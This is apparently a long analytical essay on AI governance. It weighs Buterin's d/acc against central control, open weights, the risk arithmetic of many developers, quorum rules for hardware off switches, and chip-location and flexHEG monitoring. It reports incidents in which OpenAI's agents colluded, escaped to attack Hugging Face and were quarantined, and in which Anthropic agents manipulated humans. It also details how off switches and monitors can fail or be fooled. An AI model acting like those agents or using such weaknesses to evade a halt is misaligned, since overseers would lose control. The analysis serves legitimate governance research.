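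The leading advocate of decentralization would therefore accept one of the most powerful control systems anyone has proposed. He wants it to apply equally to everyone, including militaries, but to exempt consumer devices. He opposes Leopold Aschenbrenner's strategy, in which the United States would win a decisive lead in AI and then essentially force China to accept limits.

Even so, Buterin regards a pause as a stopgap. He expects that whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years, so the pause is worth having only if people use it to build defences. His concession also weakens any claim that d/acc can replace central controls, because d/acc needs a central control if time is short.

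### The argument in 2026

Buterin's best-known opponent among people who want faster progress is Guillaume Verdon, the founder of the company Extropic, who also goes by "Beff Jezos". Verdon represents effective accelerationism (e/acc), the view that society should push technology forward as fast as possible. The two debated on a podcast that a16z crypto released on March 25 as *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026) and the investment firm a16z released again on April 9 as *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

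Verdon and Buterin both oppose an AI monopoly. According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news, Verdon argued that broad acceleration is the best antidote to monopoly, while Buterin wanted decentralized defences. Coinlive reports that Buterin considered it safer for artificial general intelligence to arrive in eight years than in four. He thought a four-year delay was worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable, but questioned whether humanity can choose the slower path.

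That doubt is a problem for d/acc, because defenders gain no extra time if nobody can bring about a delay. But Verdon's answer does little to reduce the risk of rogue AI. If every developer speeds up, perhaps none will pull far ahead, but they will all have less time to check their models.

Buterin has since criticized AI companies that see themselves as the responsible ones. *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 28, 2026) responds to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had defended a "plan C". Under this plan, companies that take alignment seriously race ahead of the others, use their lead to make a very powerful AI safe, and release it at the last possible moment. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as an openly domineering plan to win the race.

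He bases his objection on a distinction from Alexander's earlier writing. Asymmetric weapons, such as logical debate, work better for people who are right, while symmetric weapons, such as violence, work equally well for anyone. The distinction also helps in judging control infrastructure. An off switch is symmetric because it stops an opposition party's computers as easily as a rogue AI's, whereas an air filter is almost useless to a tyrant.

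EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports the more practical objection that if several companies followed plan C, each might see the others' decisions as dangerous. This would lead to an arms race between companies that all claim to be protecting the public.

### Four arguments for open weights

Many people who share Buterin's distrust of central control want developers to publish model weights so that anyone can run or modify the model. Some of their arguments are much stronger than others if misaligned takeover is a serious risk.

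One argument for openness is that it allows public scrutiny. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, made an early case for this in his 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He warned that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in the few organisations with full access, and argued that society should be able to study the technology and defend itself. Scrutiny could help with both risks, because outsiders examining a model might find a secret loyalty or a misaligned goal. However, a government could allow scrutiny without giving everybody the weights by granting access to selected researchers, though it might choose researchers who are unlikely to find anything embarrassing.

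Another argument for spreading power is that competition can stop one company from dictating prices and terms. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), by Mike Masnick, defends open models against proposals in Washington to ban or limit them. Masnick describes an open letter organised by NVIDIA, which OpenAI and Google signed only after their absence had attracted attention, and which Anthropic did not sign. Competition is weak protection against rogue AI, however, because a company that fears losing customers has a reason to skimp on safety.

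Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open models and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Iaso (2026) replies in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that the company's policies amount to a ban. A test could have that effect. The maker of a closed model can pass by promising to monitor users and block criminals, but nobody can make that promise for a model that runs on other people's computers.

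The third argument is that nobody should have a monopoly on such an important technology. *Who Owns the Machines?* (Duncan, 2026) accuses a handful of companies of using fear to lock everyone else out. To prevent this, the developer Jake Gold wants a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public, which he says would slow frontier AI development (*An open letter to Dario*, 2026). It might, because a company would earn less from a model that its competitors could copy on the first day, and so have less to spend on the next one. But the proposal exempts internal models, so companies could keep their best AI to themselves, which would create the exclusive access that makes a coup easier.

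Some advocates of spreading power doubt that a misaligned AI takeover is likely. Duncan worries more about cheap AI-powered hacking of fragile infrastructure than about a rogue superintelligence. Goertzel, who has worked on artificial general intelligence for decades, calls the thesis that superhuman AI would kill everyone "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026). In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should favor resilience (the ability to withstand and recover from harm) over nonproliferation (limits on who can have powerful AI). They think nonproliferation is hard to enforce and creates single points of failure.

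This last argument would settle the matter if it were right. If the chance of takeover is one in a thousand, and takeover and abuse are equally bad, a switch that prevents 21 per cent of takeovers is worth having only if it adds less than about 0.02 percentage points of abuse risk. But the argument doesn't show that openness would be safe if takeover were likely. A designer who is unsure how likely takeover is still needs to know what happens when one of many developers makes a terrible mistake.

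### Twenty developers and one mistake

Suppose 20 independent developers each have a 1 per cent chance per year of releasing a catastrophic system, and one such release is enough to cause a catastrophe. The chance that all 20 avoid it is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82 per cent, so the yearly risk is about 18 per cent:

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

With three developers, the risk would be about 3 per cent. For 20 developers to be as safe as three, each would have to cut its risk from 1 per cent to about 0.15 per cent. On these assumptions, spreading AI among many developers would greatly increase the risk.

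The calculation changes if other AI systems can contain a failure before it becomes a catastrophe. The table shows the risk for different rates of successful containment.

| Share of failures contained | 3 developers, one year | 20 developers, one year | 20 developers, ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 18% | 87% |
| 50% | 1.5% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 90% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 18% |
| 99% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 2.0% |

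If society could contain every failure, the number of developers would not matter for this risk. But containing 90 per cent of failures would not be enough for long, because the risk over ten years would then be as high as the risk in one year without containment.

Decentralizers can reply that the share of failures contained depends on how widely AI has spread. If only three companies have powerful AI, most potential victims can't defend themselves with anything comparable. Suppose society would contain half of all failures with three developers. With 20 developers, it would have to contain about 92.5 per cent to be equally safe. That is demanding, but not absurd if attackers depend on surprise and almost everyone has good defences.

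The developers' failures may not be independent either. If they all use the same training methods, their failures will tend to happen in the same years, which makes years without any failure more common than the calculation implies. But shared methods also make containment harder, because the systems meant to stop a rogue AI may have the same flaw.

The case for spreading power therefore depends on whether the rest of the world can contain one catastrophic AI system. Someone who thinks it can should worry most about concentrated power, while someone who thinks it cannot should want very few AI developers, or none.

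### Would other AI systems keep a rogue in check?

Some opponents of central control hope for what Buterin calls "polytheistic" AI, a world with many AI systems of similar strength. Buterin himself has doubts about it. He told 80,000 Hours that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios between them stay the same, but if the growth rate itself rises, the leader pulls further ahead.

If two AIs have capabilities of 100 and 110 and both double every year, the second always leads by 10 per cent. But if a more capable AI also improves itself faster, the lead grows. If the first grows by 100 per cent in the first year and the second by 110 per cent, and their growth rates keep rising in proportion to their capabilities, they reach 4,200 and about 6,600 after three years, a lead of 57 per cent. A sudden discovery could be worse, because whoever made it first might find all the other possible improvements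 before anyone else.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, is also very sceptical of a lasting balance, because one winner often dominates information markets. He quotes Buterin's admission that trying to keep several competing groups alive within Ethereum had made Buterin worry that such a balance is inherently unstable.

A balance also requires AI systems to oppose one another. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents worked together even though the company had meant to keep them apart. Systems from rival companies might cooperate less readily, but the incident is a reason not to assume that many AIs will act as independent guards.

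### Attack and defence in computing and biology

The chance of containing a rogue AI also depends on whether attack or defence is easier in the fields it would use. There has been a lot of evidence in 2026 that attackers in computing are getting stronger. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, who are among those most worried about rogue AI, say in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2026) that by March Anthropic's Mythos model could hack as well as a nation state. They also mention an Anthropic incident in which agents manipulated humans.

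Defenders gain from the same abilities. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing to try to head off a cybersecurity crisis. Buterin points to formal verification (proving mathematically that a program does what it should) and to better ways of isolating programs from one another. A proof can permanently rule out a whole class of attacks. But an attacker needs only one weak point, and a fix protects only the people who install it. Many hospitals and utilities run old software that they are slow to replace.

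This makes the order of events very important. In early December, US security agencies issued a joint statement on advances in cryptography and cybersecurity, and eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple and OpenAI, joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, concludes that AI will break things in ways people had not considered, and that the results could be terrifying if closed American models did not have a large lead. It helps if defenders discover such problems first, so decentralizers have to explain how defenders could get a similar head start when everyone receives the best models on the same day.

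The evidence is thinner in biology. An attacker has to make and spread a physical organism, which gives defenders more time than a computer attack does. But they may need all of that time, because installing air filters and vaccinating a population takes much longer than sending out a software update. Buterin notes that researchers developed powerful Covid vaccines within a year, using technology only about a decade old. That was fast by historical standards but far too slow to stop the pandemic. Someone designing a disease could also choose one that spreads before anyone feels ill, while Buterin imagines an outbreak that people detect early.

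Nielsen adds that companies supply too little safety because it is often a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. The makers of the Covid vaccines, for example, captured almost none of the value they created. Buterin's answer is to find decentralized ways of funding public goods, though some of his own experience is discouraging. He once proposed letting people in an Ethereum funding scheme pay to reduce the money going to projects they considered harmful, and many of them hated the idea. He concluded that decentralized groups find it very hard to deal with harmful behaviour, and that even democratic organizations often leave such decisions to a central board.

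Defensive technologies are also hard to identify. Countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive, and AI that finds flaws in software helps whoever uses it first, whether attackers or defenders. "Speed up defence" is therefore a clear instruction for air filters but not for the kind of AI that matters most here.

On this evidence, society could probably contain a clumsy rogue system, as Hugging Face did when it locked out OpenAI's agents, but nothing yet suggests that society could contain nine out of ten systems capable of taking over.

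### Weights that nobody can recall

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back. In July, OpenAI quarantined the main model responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. If the weights had been public, anyone with enough chips could have kept running it. Users can also retrain an open model to do things its developer had blocked, a step that *d/acc* calls a "speed-bump".

Waiting therefore has value, because the developer can still release the model later. If there is a 5 per cent chance that another six months of testing would reveal a catastrophic ability, those months may be very valuable. But the permanence of a release also protects users from an abusive overseer. An order like the one Anthropic received in June could not withdraw a model that people already had on their own machines.

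The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the best closed ones. This delay gives companies and governments time to find out what the new abilities are and repair the weaknesses they expose. If a dangerous ability reaches open models after six months, the delay is long enough if the most important repairs take four months, but only postpones the damage if they take two years. Gold's proposed law would eliminate this delay for any model that a company offers to the public.

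No single government controls this delay. An American ban on publishing weights would not bind Chinese developers, and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban. Limits based on training cost also go out of date quickly. California's SB-1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, but within about a year Buterin noted that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a very good one for $6 million.

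### How decentralizers answer the rogue-AI fear

Decentralizers can reply that a few reckless developers could pose as much risk as many careful ones. If three companies in a desperate race each had a 7 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophic release, perhaps because secrecy hid their mistakes from outsiders, the total risk would be about 20 per cent, slightly more than with 20 careful developers. This example shows that risk depends on how developers behave as well as how many there are. But it does not show that having more developers makes each of them more careful, and competition could easily have the opposite effect.

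Advocates of spreading power can also argue that people do not want to be protected by a monopoly. Buterin, the creator of Ethereum, ran nine Twitter polls asking whether people would prefer a single body to have advanced AI ten years before everyone else, or a ten-year delay for all. A majority chose the delay every time. Nielsen points out that Buterin's followers are especially likely to distrust central institutions, so the polls are weak evidence of what the public thinks. The results also support a delay for everybody, which someone would have to enforce, rather than immediate access.

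A harder problem for d/acc is what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", inventions as destructive and easy to make as the home-made nuclear bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment. Nielsen considers d/acc very sensible if no such recipes exist. If they do, better defences would not be enough, and the only sensible protection may be to keep anyone from learning them. That probably requires the secrecy and surveillance that decentralizers most want to avoid. Decentralizers have no convincing answer to this, though their opponents do not know whether such recipes exist.

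Buterin's newest suggestion, a "transparent sandbox", moves towards a compromise. It would physically divide a model's weights between jurisdictions so that no single organisation could easily control the whole model, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). People could still stop the model, which they could not do if its weights were published. But the sandbox is still a central control with several overseers, and how well it guards against either danger depends on how many of them must agree before the model can run.

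## Deciding who can stop the machines and how many must agree

Buterin's sandbox would divide control of a model among several bodies. A designer can divide control of the chips in the same way, but how many bodies should have to agree depends on whether the off switch stops the chips or leaves them running when those bodies do nothing.

### Two kinds of off switch

In a stop-order design, chips run unless authorised bodies order them to stop. In a run-permission design, chips stop unless authorised bodies regularly sign a message that lets them continue. The quorum is the number of bodies that must agree before an action takes effect.

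*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) favours run-permission, under which a chip stops when its permission runs out, because a stop order cannot reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and offline. Stop orders are simpler where the owner cooperates. But unplugging a data centre would also stop any other important computing there, so *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends housing AI chips separately.

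Trouble among the overseers has opposite effects in the two designs. This table assumes three bodies, which must all agree to let the chips run in one design and to stop them in the other.

| Situation | All three must sign for chips to run | All three must order a stop |
|---|---|---|
| One body is absent | Chips stop when the last permission expires | Chips keep running, and nobody can halt them |
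| The bodies disagree about the danger | Chips stop | Chips keep running |
| Abusers capture one body | They can halt everything | They can block any halt |
| One body loses its key and has no backup | Chips stop for good | The off switch no longer works |
| A thief steals all three keys | The thief can keep chips running through a halt | The thief can halt everything |

A group that takes over the body in charge of shutdowns can do harm under either design. If chips need the body's permission to run, the group can stop everyone's chips by withholding it. If chips run until the body orders them to stop, the group can protect a reckless AI project by refusing to give the order.

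### Buterin's weekly signatures

Petrie leaves open who should give permission. Buterin's proposal of January 2025, in *d/acc*, is more specific. It would work as follows.

1. Manufacturers fit a secure chip to industrial-scale AI hardware, but not to consumer devices.
2. Once a week, three major international bodies each sign a permission to run. At least one of them must have no military affiliation.
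3. The hardware checks for all three signatures and stops if any is missing.
4. The same signatures work on every device, so the bodies cannot let one machine run without letting them all run. The hardware could also demand proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public record that is very hard to alter.
5. In a crisis the signatures stop, and the world's available compute falls by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years.

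A cut of that size would slow AI development without ending it. A training run that takes three months would take two and a half years with a tenth of the chips, and 25 years with a hundredth. Buterin has stuck to this goal, and Basu (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, reports that he preferred it to Senator Sanders' proposal to halt construction of large AI data centres.

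Buterin exempts consumer devices because he doesn't want kill switches in people's laptops. He also expects the nuisance of going online every week to discourage governments from extending the scheme to those devices. He argues that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until a crisis comes.

The scheme could not deliver such a large cut soon, because existing chips have no such lock and, as Petrie points out, new hardware takes years to design and longer to displace the old. It would also be slow in an emergency. If the danger appears at a random moment, the current signatures have three and a half days left on average. In July, OpenAI's agents took three days to get from their message board to Hugging Face. Weekly signatures are therefore better suited to a long pause in AI development than to catching an escaped agent.

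### Any one body can halt everything

If three bodies must all sign for the chips to run, any one of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) discusses a similar scheme for starting large training runs and calls it "akin to distributing a veto".

Some illustrative numbers show how much this matters. Suppose each body has a 5 per cent chance of capture by people who would halt the chips for their own ends, and a 30 per cent chance of failing to act in a real emergency. Suppose too that what happens to one body has no bearing on the others. If all three must sign for the chips to run, one captured body is enough for a wrongful halt, while a real emergency goes unanswered only if all three fail:

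Wrongful halt: 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

Failure to halt: 0.3³ = 2.7%

If all three must order a stop, a wrongful halt requires three captured bodies, but one failure is enough to leave a rogue AI running:

Wrongful halt: 0.05³ ≈ 0.01%

Failure to halt: 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%

A two-of-three rule falls between these extremes, because two bodies have to go wrong before the system does.

| Who can cause a halt | Wrongful halt | Failure to halt |
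|---|---|---|
| A single overseer | 5% | 30% |
| Any one of three (three-of-three permission to run) | 14.3% | 2.7% |
| Any two of three | 0.7% | 21.6% |
| Only all three together (three-of-three stop orders) | 0.01% | 65.7% |

Of the four rules, Buterin's therefore protects best against rogue AI and worst against abusive overseers. A two-of-three rule protects against both risks better than a single overseer does.

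A designer should ask how many bodies it takes to cause a halt, whether the rule is framed as permission to run or an order to stop. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep chips running. Under this run-permission design, the chips stop only if every state refuses a licence, so with three states the figures are the same as for a rule that requires stop orders from all three.

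In the table, a failure to act means that a body wrongly sees no emergency and lets the chips run. Under run-permission, however, the chips stop if the body is paralysed and doesn't give permission. This makes run-permission somewhat safer against rogue AI than the table implies, but it also creates a risk of accidental halts.

### Lost keys and missed signatures

Three bodies signing every week must produce 156 signatures a year. If each has a one in a thousand chance of being late, the chance of at least one accidental halt in a year is about 14 per cent. If the chips needed only two of the three signatures, the chance would be less than 0.02 per cent.

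In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of specialists in codes, held an online election whose result could be read only with the keys of all three trustees. One trustee lost his key, and the society had to void the election, according to Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. In a statement reproduced by Gutmann (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, the society explained that it had required all three keys to stop any two trustees from colluding. For the new election it required only two, which protects against the loss of one key but allows two trustees to collude.

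The closest working example of regular signing protects the system that directs internet users to the right website. Every three months, at least three trusted engineers from around the world travel to one of two secure sites in the United States to help sign its master keys (Schneier, 2020, *DNSSEC Keysigning Ceremony Postponed Because of Locked Safe*). Davies writes in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that in ten years the organisers had fixed every problem on the day itself.

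In February 2020, a safe would not open, which delayed the key signing ceremony. IANA, which runs the ceremony, announced the delay in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020), and workers spent about 20 hours drilling through the lock. Two months later, the pandemic kept the engineers at home. Four of them handed their credentials to IANA employees and watched remotely. The group also signed enough material for nine months instead of three. According to Domain Incite, the last resort was to suspend signing altogether.

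The signing succeeded both times, which is good evidence that people can keep such a routine going for years. But the emergency measures would be worrying in a system for controlling AI, because they would put several bodies' credentials in the hands of one employer's staff. Signatures that last nine months could also delay a halt by nine months. Designers should plan for such disruption. Petrie suggests permissions that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

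### When one cause captures all three

The figures so far assume that capturing one body does not make it easier to capture another. Suppose instead that a fifth of each body's capture risk comes from a cause that hits all three at once, such as a government that comes to dominate them all. Each body then has a 1 per cent chance of capture through the shared cause and a 4 per cent chance of capture on its own. The chance of a wrongful halt becomes:

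Two-of-three: 0.01 + 0.99 × (3 × 0.04² × 0.96 + 0.04³) ≈ 1.5%

Three-of-three stop orders: 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04³ ≈ 1.0%

Shared causes of error remove most of the benefit of requiring more bodies to agree. If the bodies err independently, moving from two-of-three to unanimous stop orders cuts the chance of a wrongful halt by a factor of nearly 60. Shared causes reduce that cut to less than a third, while the move still triples the chance of failing to halt. They also keep the chance of a wrongful halt at 1 per cent or more, however many of these bodies must agree.

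Adding members works better than requiring unanimity. If any three of five similar bodies can order a stop, the chance of a wrongful halt is about 1.1 per cent, almost as low as when three bodies must all agree. The chance of failing to halt drops from 65.7 per cent to 16.3 per cent.

Engineers call this calculation the beta-factor model. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models*, trace it to the nuclear industry in 1974. According to a handbook from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, the model is useful when there is little information about shared failures, as is the case here. But it assumes that a shared cause always makes the whole group fail. Govardhan Rao and colleagues found that for larger groups it predicts more failures than engineers observe. It could also understate the risk of failure under a two-of-three rule, because it ignores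 causes that capture exactly two bodies.

Several signers can fail together if they rely on the same software. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole $1.46 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit through a transaction validly signed by three of six authorised people, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025). The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* reports that the hackers had tricked a developer at the outside company whose software Bybit used for signing. All the signers used that software, so the hackers could show each of them a false transaction, as Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) explains. The signers approved it without checking the full details on their own hardware devices, according to an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. Bodies that control AI chips should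 therefore use separately built software to check what they are signing.

The bodies can also fail to act for a shared reason. If all three rely on the same monitor and a rogue AI fools it, none of them will see an emergency. If a fifth of each body's 30 per cent chance of inaction comes from shared causes like this, Buterin's three-of-three rule would fail to halt a rogue AI about 7.3 per cent of the time instead of 2.7 per cent.

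### Choosing bodies with different masters

Nuclear engineers look for shared causes of failure by asking whether components have the same working conditions, surroundings, manufacturer or maintenance. The designer of a quorum can similarly ask who funds each body, who appoints its head, whose police could enter its offices and where it gets its information about AI. Buterin's condition that one body have no military ties removes one shared cause, but would help little if a single government funded all three bodies.

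One remedy is to choose bodies that answer to rival governments. Rivals are unlikely to be captured by the same party, but they may struggle to agree that an emergency is real. Suppose that choosing rivals cuts the shared part of the capture risk from a fifth to a twentieth, but raises each body's chance of failing to act from 30 to 40 per cent. Under a two-of-three rule, the chance of a wrongful halt falls from 1.5 to 0.9 per cent, but the chance of failing to halt rises from 21.6 to 35.2 per cent, so someone who mainly fears rogue AI would reject the change.

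Aarne and Petrie see a similar tension in agreements where every member must approve a new restriction. A larger and more diverse membership makes abuse harder, but every restriction must then be acceptable to the member most willing to take risks. They also expect major states to insist on a veto, because otherwise the other members could act together against one state, for example by restricting a type of chip that only that state uses.

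### Halting everyone or no one

That kind of targeting is possible only if overseers can treat some chips differently from others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes such a system, in which an authority could refuse to renew permission for a chip that is found in a prohibited country or is linked to a banned user. This would help against smugglers and could stop one rogue system while leaving everyone else's chips running. It would also let an abusive overseer cut off an opposition party or shut down a favoured company's competitors.

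Buterin's all-or-nothing rule prevents both selective denial and exemptions, including exemptions for the overseers' own armies. He prefers a hardware lock to legal shutdown orders because governments can easily write exceptions into a law. But the rule leaves the bodies no option between doing nothing and shutting down most of the world's AI hardware. They would probably hesitate to do that over one escaped agent, so the chance that they fail to act could be well above 30 per cent.

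The rule also makes blackmail possible. A captured body could threaten to halt everyone unless other governments lifted sanctions or handed over technology. The threat would be most believable from a country with few AI chips of its own, because it would lose the least. Aarne and Petrie describe a worse case, in which one overseer secretly finds a way around the lock on its own chips and then refuses to sign for anyone else's. A halt would then give that overseer exclusive access to powerful AI.

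A two-of-three rule prevents a lone blackmailer from carrying out this threat. Another defence is to make a halt less disruptive. Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips without a current permission could still do limited work, such as running models the authorities had already confirmed to be safe, but expect this to be very hard to build into early versions.

Protecting keys against theft can conflict with the all-or-nothing rule. Petrie recommends giving different batches of chips different keys, so that a thief who steals one set can unlock only part of the world's stock. But overseers could then sign for one batch and not another, which makes selective denial possible again. Petrie's other suggestions, such as splitting the signing power among several parties and keeping keys in certified secure hardware, don't have this drawback. He also recommends keeping backup copies in several countries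 in case an attacker destroys the originals, although each copy must also be guarded.

### Which quorum is worth having?

The shutdown switch in the earlier example had a 0.7 chance that overseers would find a rogue system and get an order out. One body with a 30 per cent chance of failing to act gives the same figure. If finding the system is not the obstacle, the designer can replace the 0.7 with the figure for each quorum to see what share of takeovers the switch would prevent:

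Any one of three can halt: 0.6 × 0.973 × 0.5 ≈ 0.29

Any two of three can halt: 0.6 × 0.784 × 0.5 ≈ 0.24

Only all three can halt: 0.6 × 0.343 × 0.5 ≈ 0.10

Suppose the chance of takeover is 10 per cent, a fifth of the capture risk is shared, and lasting abuse would be as bad as a takeover. Letting any one body halt the chips then cuts takeover risk by nearly 0.6 percentage points more than requiring two of three to agree, but it raises the chance of a wrongful halt by about 11 points. It is the better choice only if fewer than about one in twenty wrongful halts would give somebody lasting illegitimate power. The all-or-nothing rule makes that condition more plausible, because a halt that hits everyone is a poor way to seize a country, though the possibility of blackmail makes it less plausible.

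On these figures, requiring unanimity for a stop order is worse than requiring two of three to agree, even if every wrongful halt leads to lasting abuse. Unanimity lowers the chance of a wrongful halt by less than half a percentage point but reduces protection against takeover by 1.3 points. If the chance of takeover is only 1 per cent, however, unanimity becomes better once about three in ten wrongful halts would lead to lasting abuse.

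### How long should a halt last?

A stop order can expire automatically, say after two weeks, unless a quorum renews it. This limits the damage abusers can do if they control the overseers only briefly. Under Buterin's rule, a halt instead lasts until all three bodies sign again, so any one of them can prolong it indefinitely.

Aarne and Petrie consider letting a majority, or even a single body, extend the most recent permission when the members cannot agree. Either rule would end the deadlock but also change the quorum. If any one body can keep the chips running, a halt again needs all three, and the chance of failing to halt returns to 65.7 per cent. They also warn that a body might publicly agree to a new restriction and then secretly sign an extension for its own data centres. Buterin's idea of accepting only published signatures would expose such an extension.

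Expiry is dangerous if the threat is still there when the chips restart, as it was when OpenAI resumed testing in July.

The cryptocurrency network Arbitrum requires a quorum to order a halt, and its halts do not expire. Over a weekend in April 2026, thieves took $292 million from the Kelp DAO project. Late on the Monday, Arbitrum's Security Council froze about $71 million of it, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). The council can act only if nine of its 12 members agree, and exactly nine did, after what one of them called "countless hours" of debate, Traders Union's *Arbitrum locks more than 30,000 ETH stolen from Kelp DAO* reports. If each member independently had a 30 per cent chance of failing to act, such a council would fall short of nine about half the time.

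The council cannot release the money without a further decision by Arbitrum's wider governance. Most users who replied to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) approved of the freeze, but several were uneasy that the council had shown it could move anybody's funds, with no published rules on when it may do so. The overseers of an AI off switch would need such rules before the first emergency, while nobody knows whose machines they will stop.

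A designer can get some of the speed of a single overseer and some of the safety of a quorum by making short halts easier to order than long ones. For example, any one of three bodies might be able to stop the chips for three days, after which two would have to agree to extend the halt. With a fifth of the capture risk shared, the chance of a wrongful short halt would be about 12 per cent, and of a wrongful long one only 1.5 per cent. In a real emergency, the other two bodies would have three days to examine the evidence. The rules would also have to stop a body from ordering one short halt after another, though even a single three-day halt could disrupt an election.

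## Deciding what the overseers can see

A body with three days to decide whether to extend a halt needs evidence about what the machines are doing. Seeing more helps an overseer judge whether an AI is dangerous, but it also lets the overseer learn more about people it wants to control.

### Five levels of visibility

Tracking options range from a list of chip buyers to the words that users type. This table starts with the least revealing.

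| What overseers see | What they could learn about a dangerous project | What an abuser could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records | Who is buying enough chips to train an advanced model | Which companies and institutions to pressure |
| Chip location | Chips have moved to a banned country or gone missing | Which buildings to raid or sabotage |
| Total compute used | A training run has passed an agreed limit | Which rival is about to finish a powerful model |
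| Properties of a training run | The developer used a risky method or skipped a safety test | Trade secrets, and which books and newspapers a model learned from |
| Content of use | An agent is breaking into a company, or a user is designing a weapon | What journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians ask an AI |

Sales records miss chips that a buyer resells, and a chip's location doesn't show what it is doing. Sales records and location checks would also probably miss an AI that had already escaped. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's own computers, so neither would have shown anything unusual. An overseer would have had to look at what the agents were doing or writing to one another.

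Letting overseers see more therefore has a safety benefit, which a designer can weigh using the break-even rule. Suppose the chance of takeover is 10 per cent and lasting abuse would be as bad as a takeover. In this made-up example, each row includes everything in the rows above it, and the last three columns are in percentage points.

| Overseers see everything down to | Share of takeovers prevented | Takeover risk removed | Abuse risk added | Net benefit |
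|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records | 1% | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Chip location | 2% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Total compute used | 5% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Properties of a training run | 8% | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Content of use | 12% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

A designer should test each extra level of visibility separately, because a system can remove more risk than it adds and still be worse than a system that shows the overseers less. Reading what everybody types passes the break-even rule here, but the overseers would do better to stop one level earlier, at training runs. Moving from training runs to content removes another 0.4 points of takeover risk but adds 0.75 points of abuse risk, which is worthwhile only if the chance of takeover is above about 19 per cent.

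### Locating a chip by signal delay

As explained earlier, the delay before a chip answers a trusted server limits how far away it can be. The chip proves its identity by signing a random number from the server with a secret key. Since the signal has to travel both ways, the chip's greatest possible distance is

speed of light × delay ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending a request, the chip is at most 750 kilometres away, so it could be in Malaysia or Singapore but not in China. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the limit is 4,500 kilometres, so the chip could be in Beijing.

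Internet signals take indirect routes and wait in queues, so a chip is usually much closer to the server than this physical limit. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe systems that estimate the distance from typical delays and combine the results from several servers. These estimates are tighter, but a smuggler can make a chip seem closer than it is by renting a fast private line. This doesn't work against the physical limit, because no line can carry signals faster than light.

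A chip's slow reply to the server could mean that it has been smuggled or that it has a poor connection. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume smuggling, but this would also penalise honest owners with poor connections. An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could copy it to another chip near the server, which would then reply in place of the smuggled one.

Location checks need not reveal exactly where a chip is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chip could deliberately delay its reply, so that the server learns only that the chip is somewhere in the permitted region. Without this delay, the check can usually identify only the country, but a server very close to the chip can locate it much more precisely. An overseer with servers in every city could therefore use a check meant to catch smuggling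 to map data centres, so the rules should also limit where the servers may be.

### How flexHEG would work

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) are a proposed way to check much more than location without handing over the underlying data. David Dalrymple developed the original concept, and Petrie, Aarne and colleagues set out a broader version in a three-part study for ARIA, a British research funding agency.

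1. The manufacturer seals an AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure, together with a guarantee processor, a smaller chip that monitors the main one.
2. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes the guarantee processor, which can inspect it, encrypt it and sign statements about it with a secret key.
3. The guarantee processor can also enforce a ruleset. For example, it might block any training run above a certain size that lacks particular safety features. This step is optional, because a flexHEG can simply verify what a chip has done.
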